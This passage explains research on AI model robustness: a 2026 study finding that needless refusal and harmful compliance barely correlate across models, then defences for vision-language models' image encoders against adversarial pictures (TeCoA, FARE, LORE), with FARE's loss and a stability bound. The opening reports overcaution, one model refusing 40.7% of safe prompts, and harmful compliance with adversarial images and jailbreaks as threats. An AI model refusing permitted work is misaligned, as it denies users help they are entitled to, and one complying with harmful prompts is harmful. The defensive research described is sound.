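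A model that refuses more often is not necessarily safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the rates of needless refusal and harmful compliance across 21 models. One model refused 40.7% of safe prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. The correlation compares models with different training, so a single model can still face a trade-off, as Hu and colleagues found when they varied the strength of DAT.

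### Robust image encoders

Many language models also accept pictures, to which the usual pixel budget applies. Vision-language models such as LLaVA pass a picture through an image encoder, often CLIP's, and feed the resulting embedding to the language model. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give matching images and texts similar embeddings. It can classify a picture without further training by choosing the description whose embedding is closest to the picture's.

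An early defence, TeCoA, trains the encoder adversarially to classify labelled images. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), this tends to overfit to the data set used. *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced FARE, which needs neither labels nor texts. If φ is the encoder in training and φ₀ a frozen copy of the original, FARE minimises

average of [ max over permitted images z near x of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖₂² ]

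In each training step, an attack searches for the permitted image z whose embedding is furthest from the original embedding of x, and the update moves z's embedding back towards that original. The original embedding must stay fixed, because if the loss compared φ(z) with φ(x) instead, the encoder could reduce the loss to zero by giving every image the same embedding.

A small loss keeps classification stable. If no permitted change moves the embedding more than 0.02, the loss, which is the squared distance, is at most 0.0004. CLIP's score for a description is the dot product of the image and description embeddings. If the description embeddings have length 1, each score changes by at most 0.02, and the gap between two scores changes by at most 0.04. A description that originally leads by 0.05 therefore stays ahead. A small loss found with PGD doesn't certify this stability, because PGD may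 underestimate how far the embedding can move.

The clean image is one of the permitted images, so a small loss also keeps its embedding close to the original. Developers can therefore put the new encoder into an existing vision-language model without retraining the rest. When the loss can't reach zero, there is still a trade-off between robustness and keeping clean embeddings close to the originals. *LORE* (2025) uses constrained optimisation to balance robustness against performance on clean images. It also works on DINOv2, an encoder trained without text. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reintroduces language into training to improve robustness on new classification tasks.

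For a vision-language model, a stable embedding limits how much an altered picture can change what the language model receives. FARE doesn't train the language model itself, so the answer may still change if that model is very sensitive to small differences in the embedding. A robust encoder also doesn't protect against a jailbreak in the text of the prompt.
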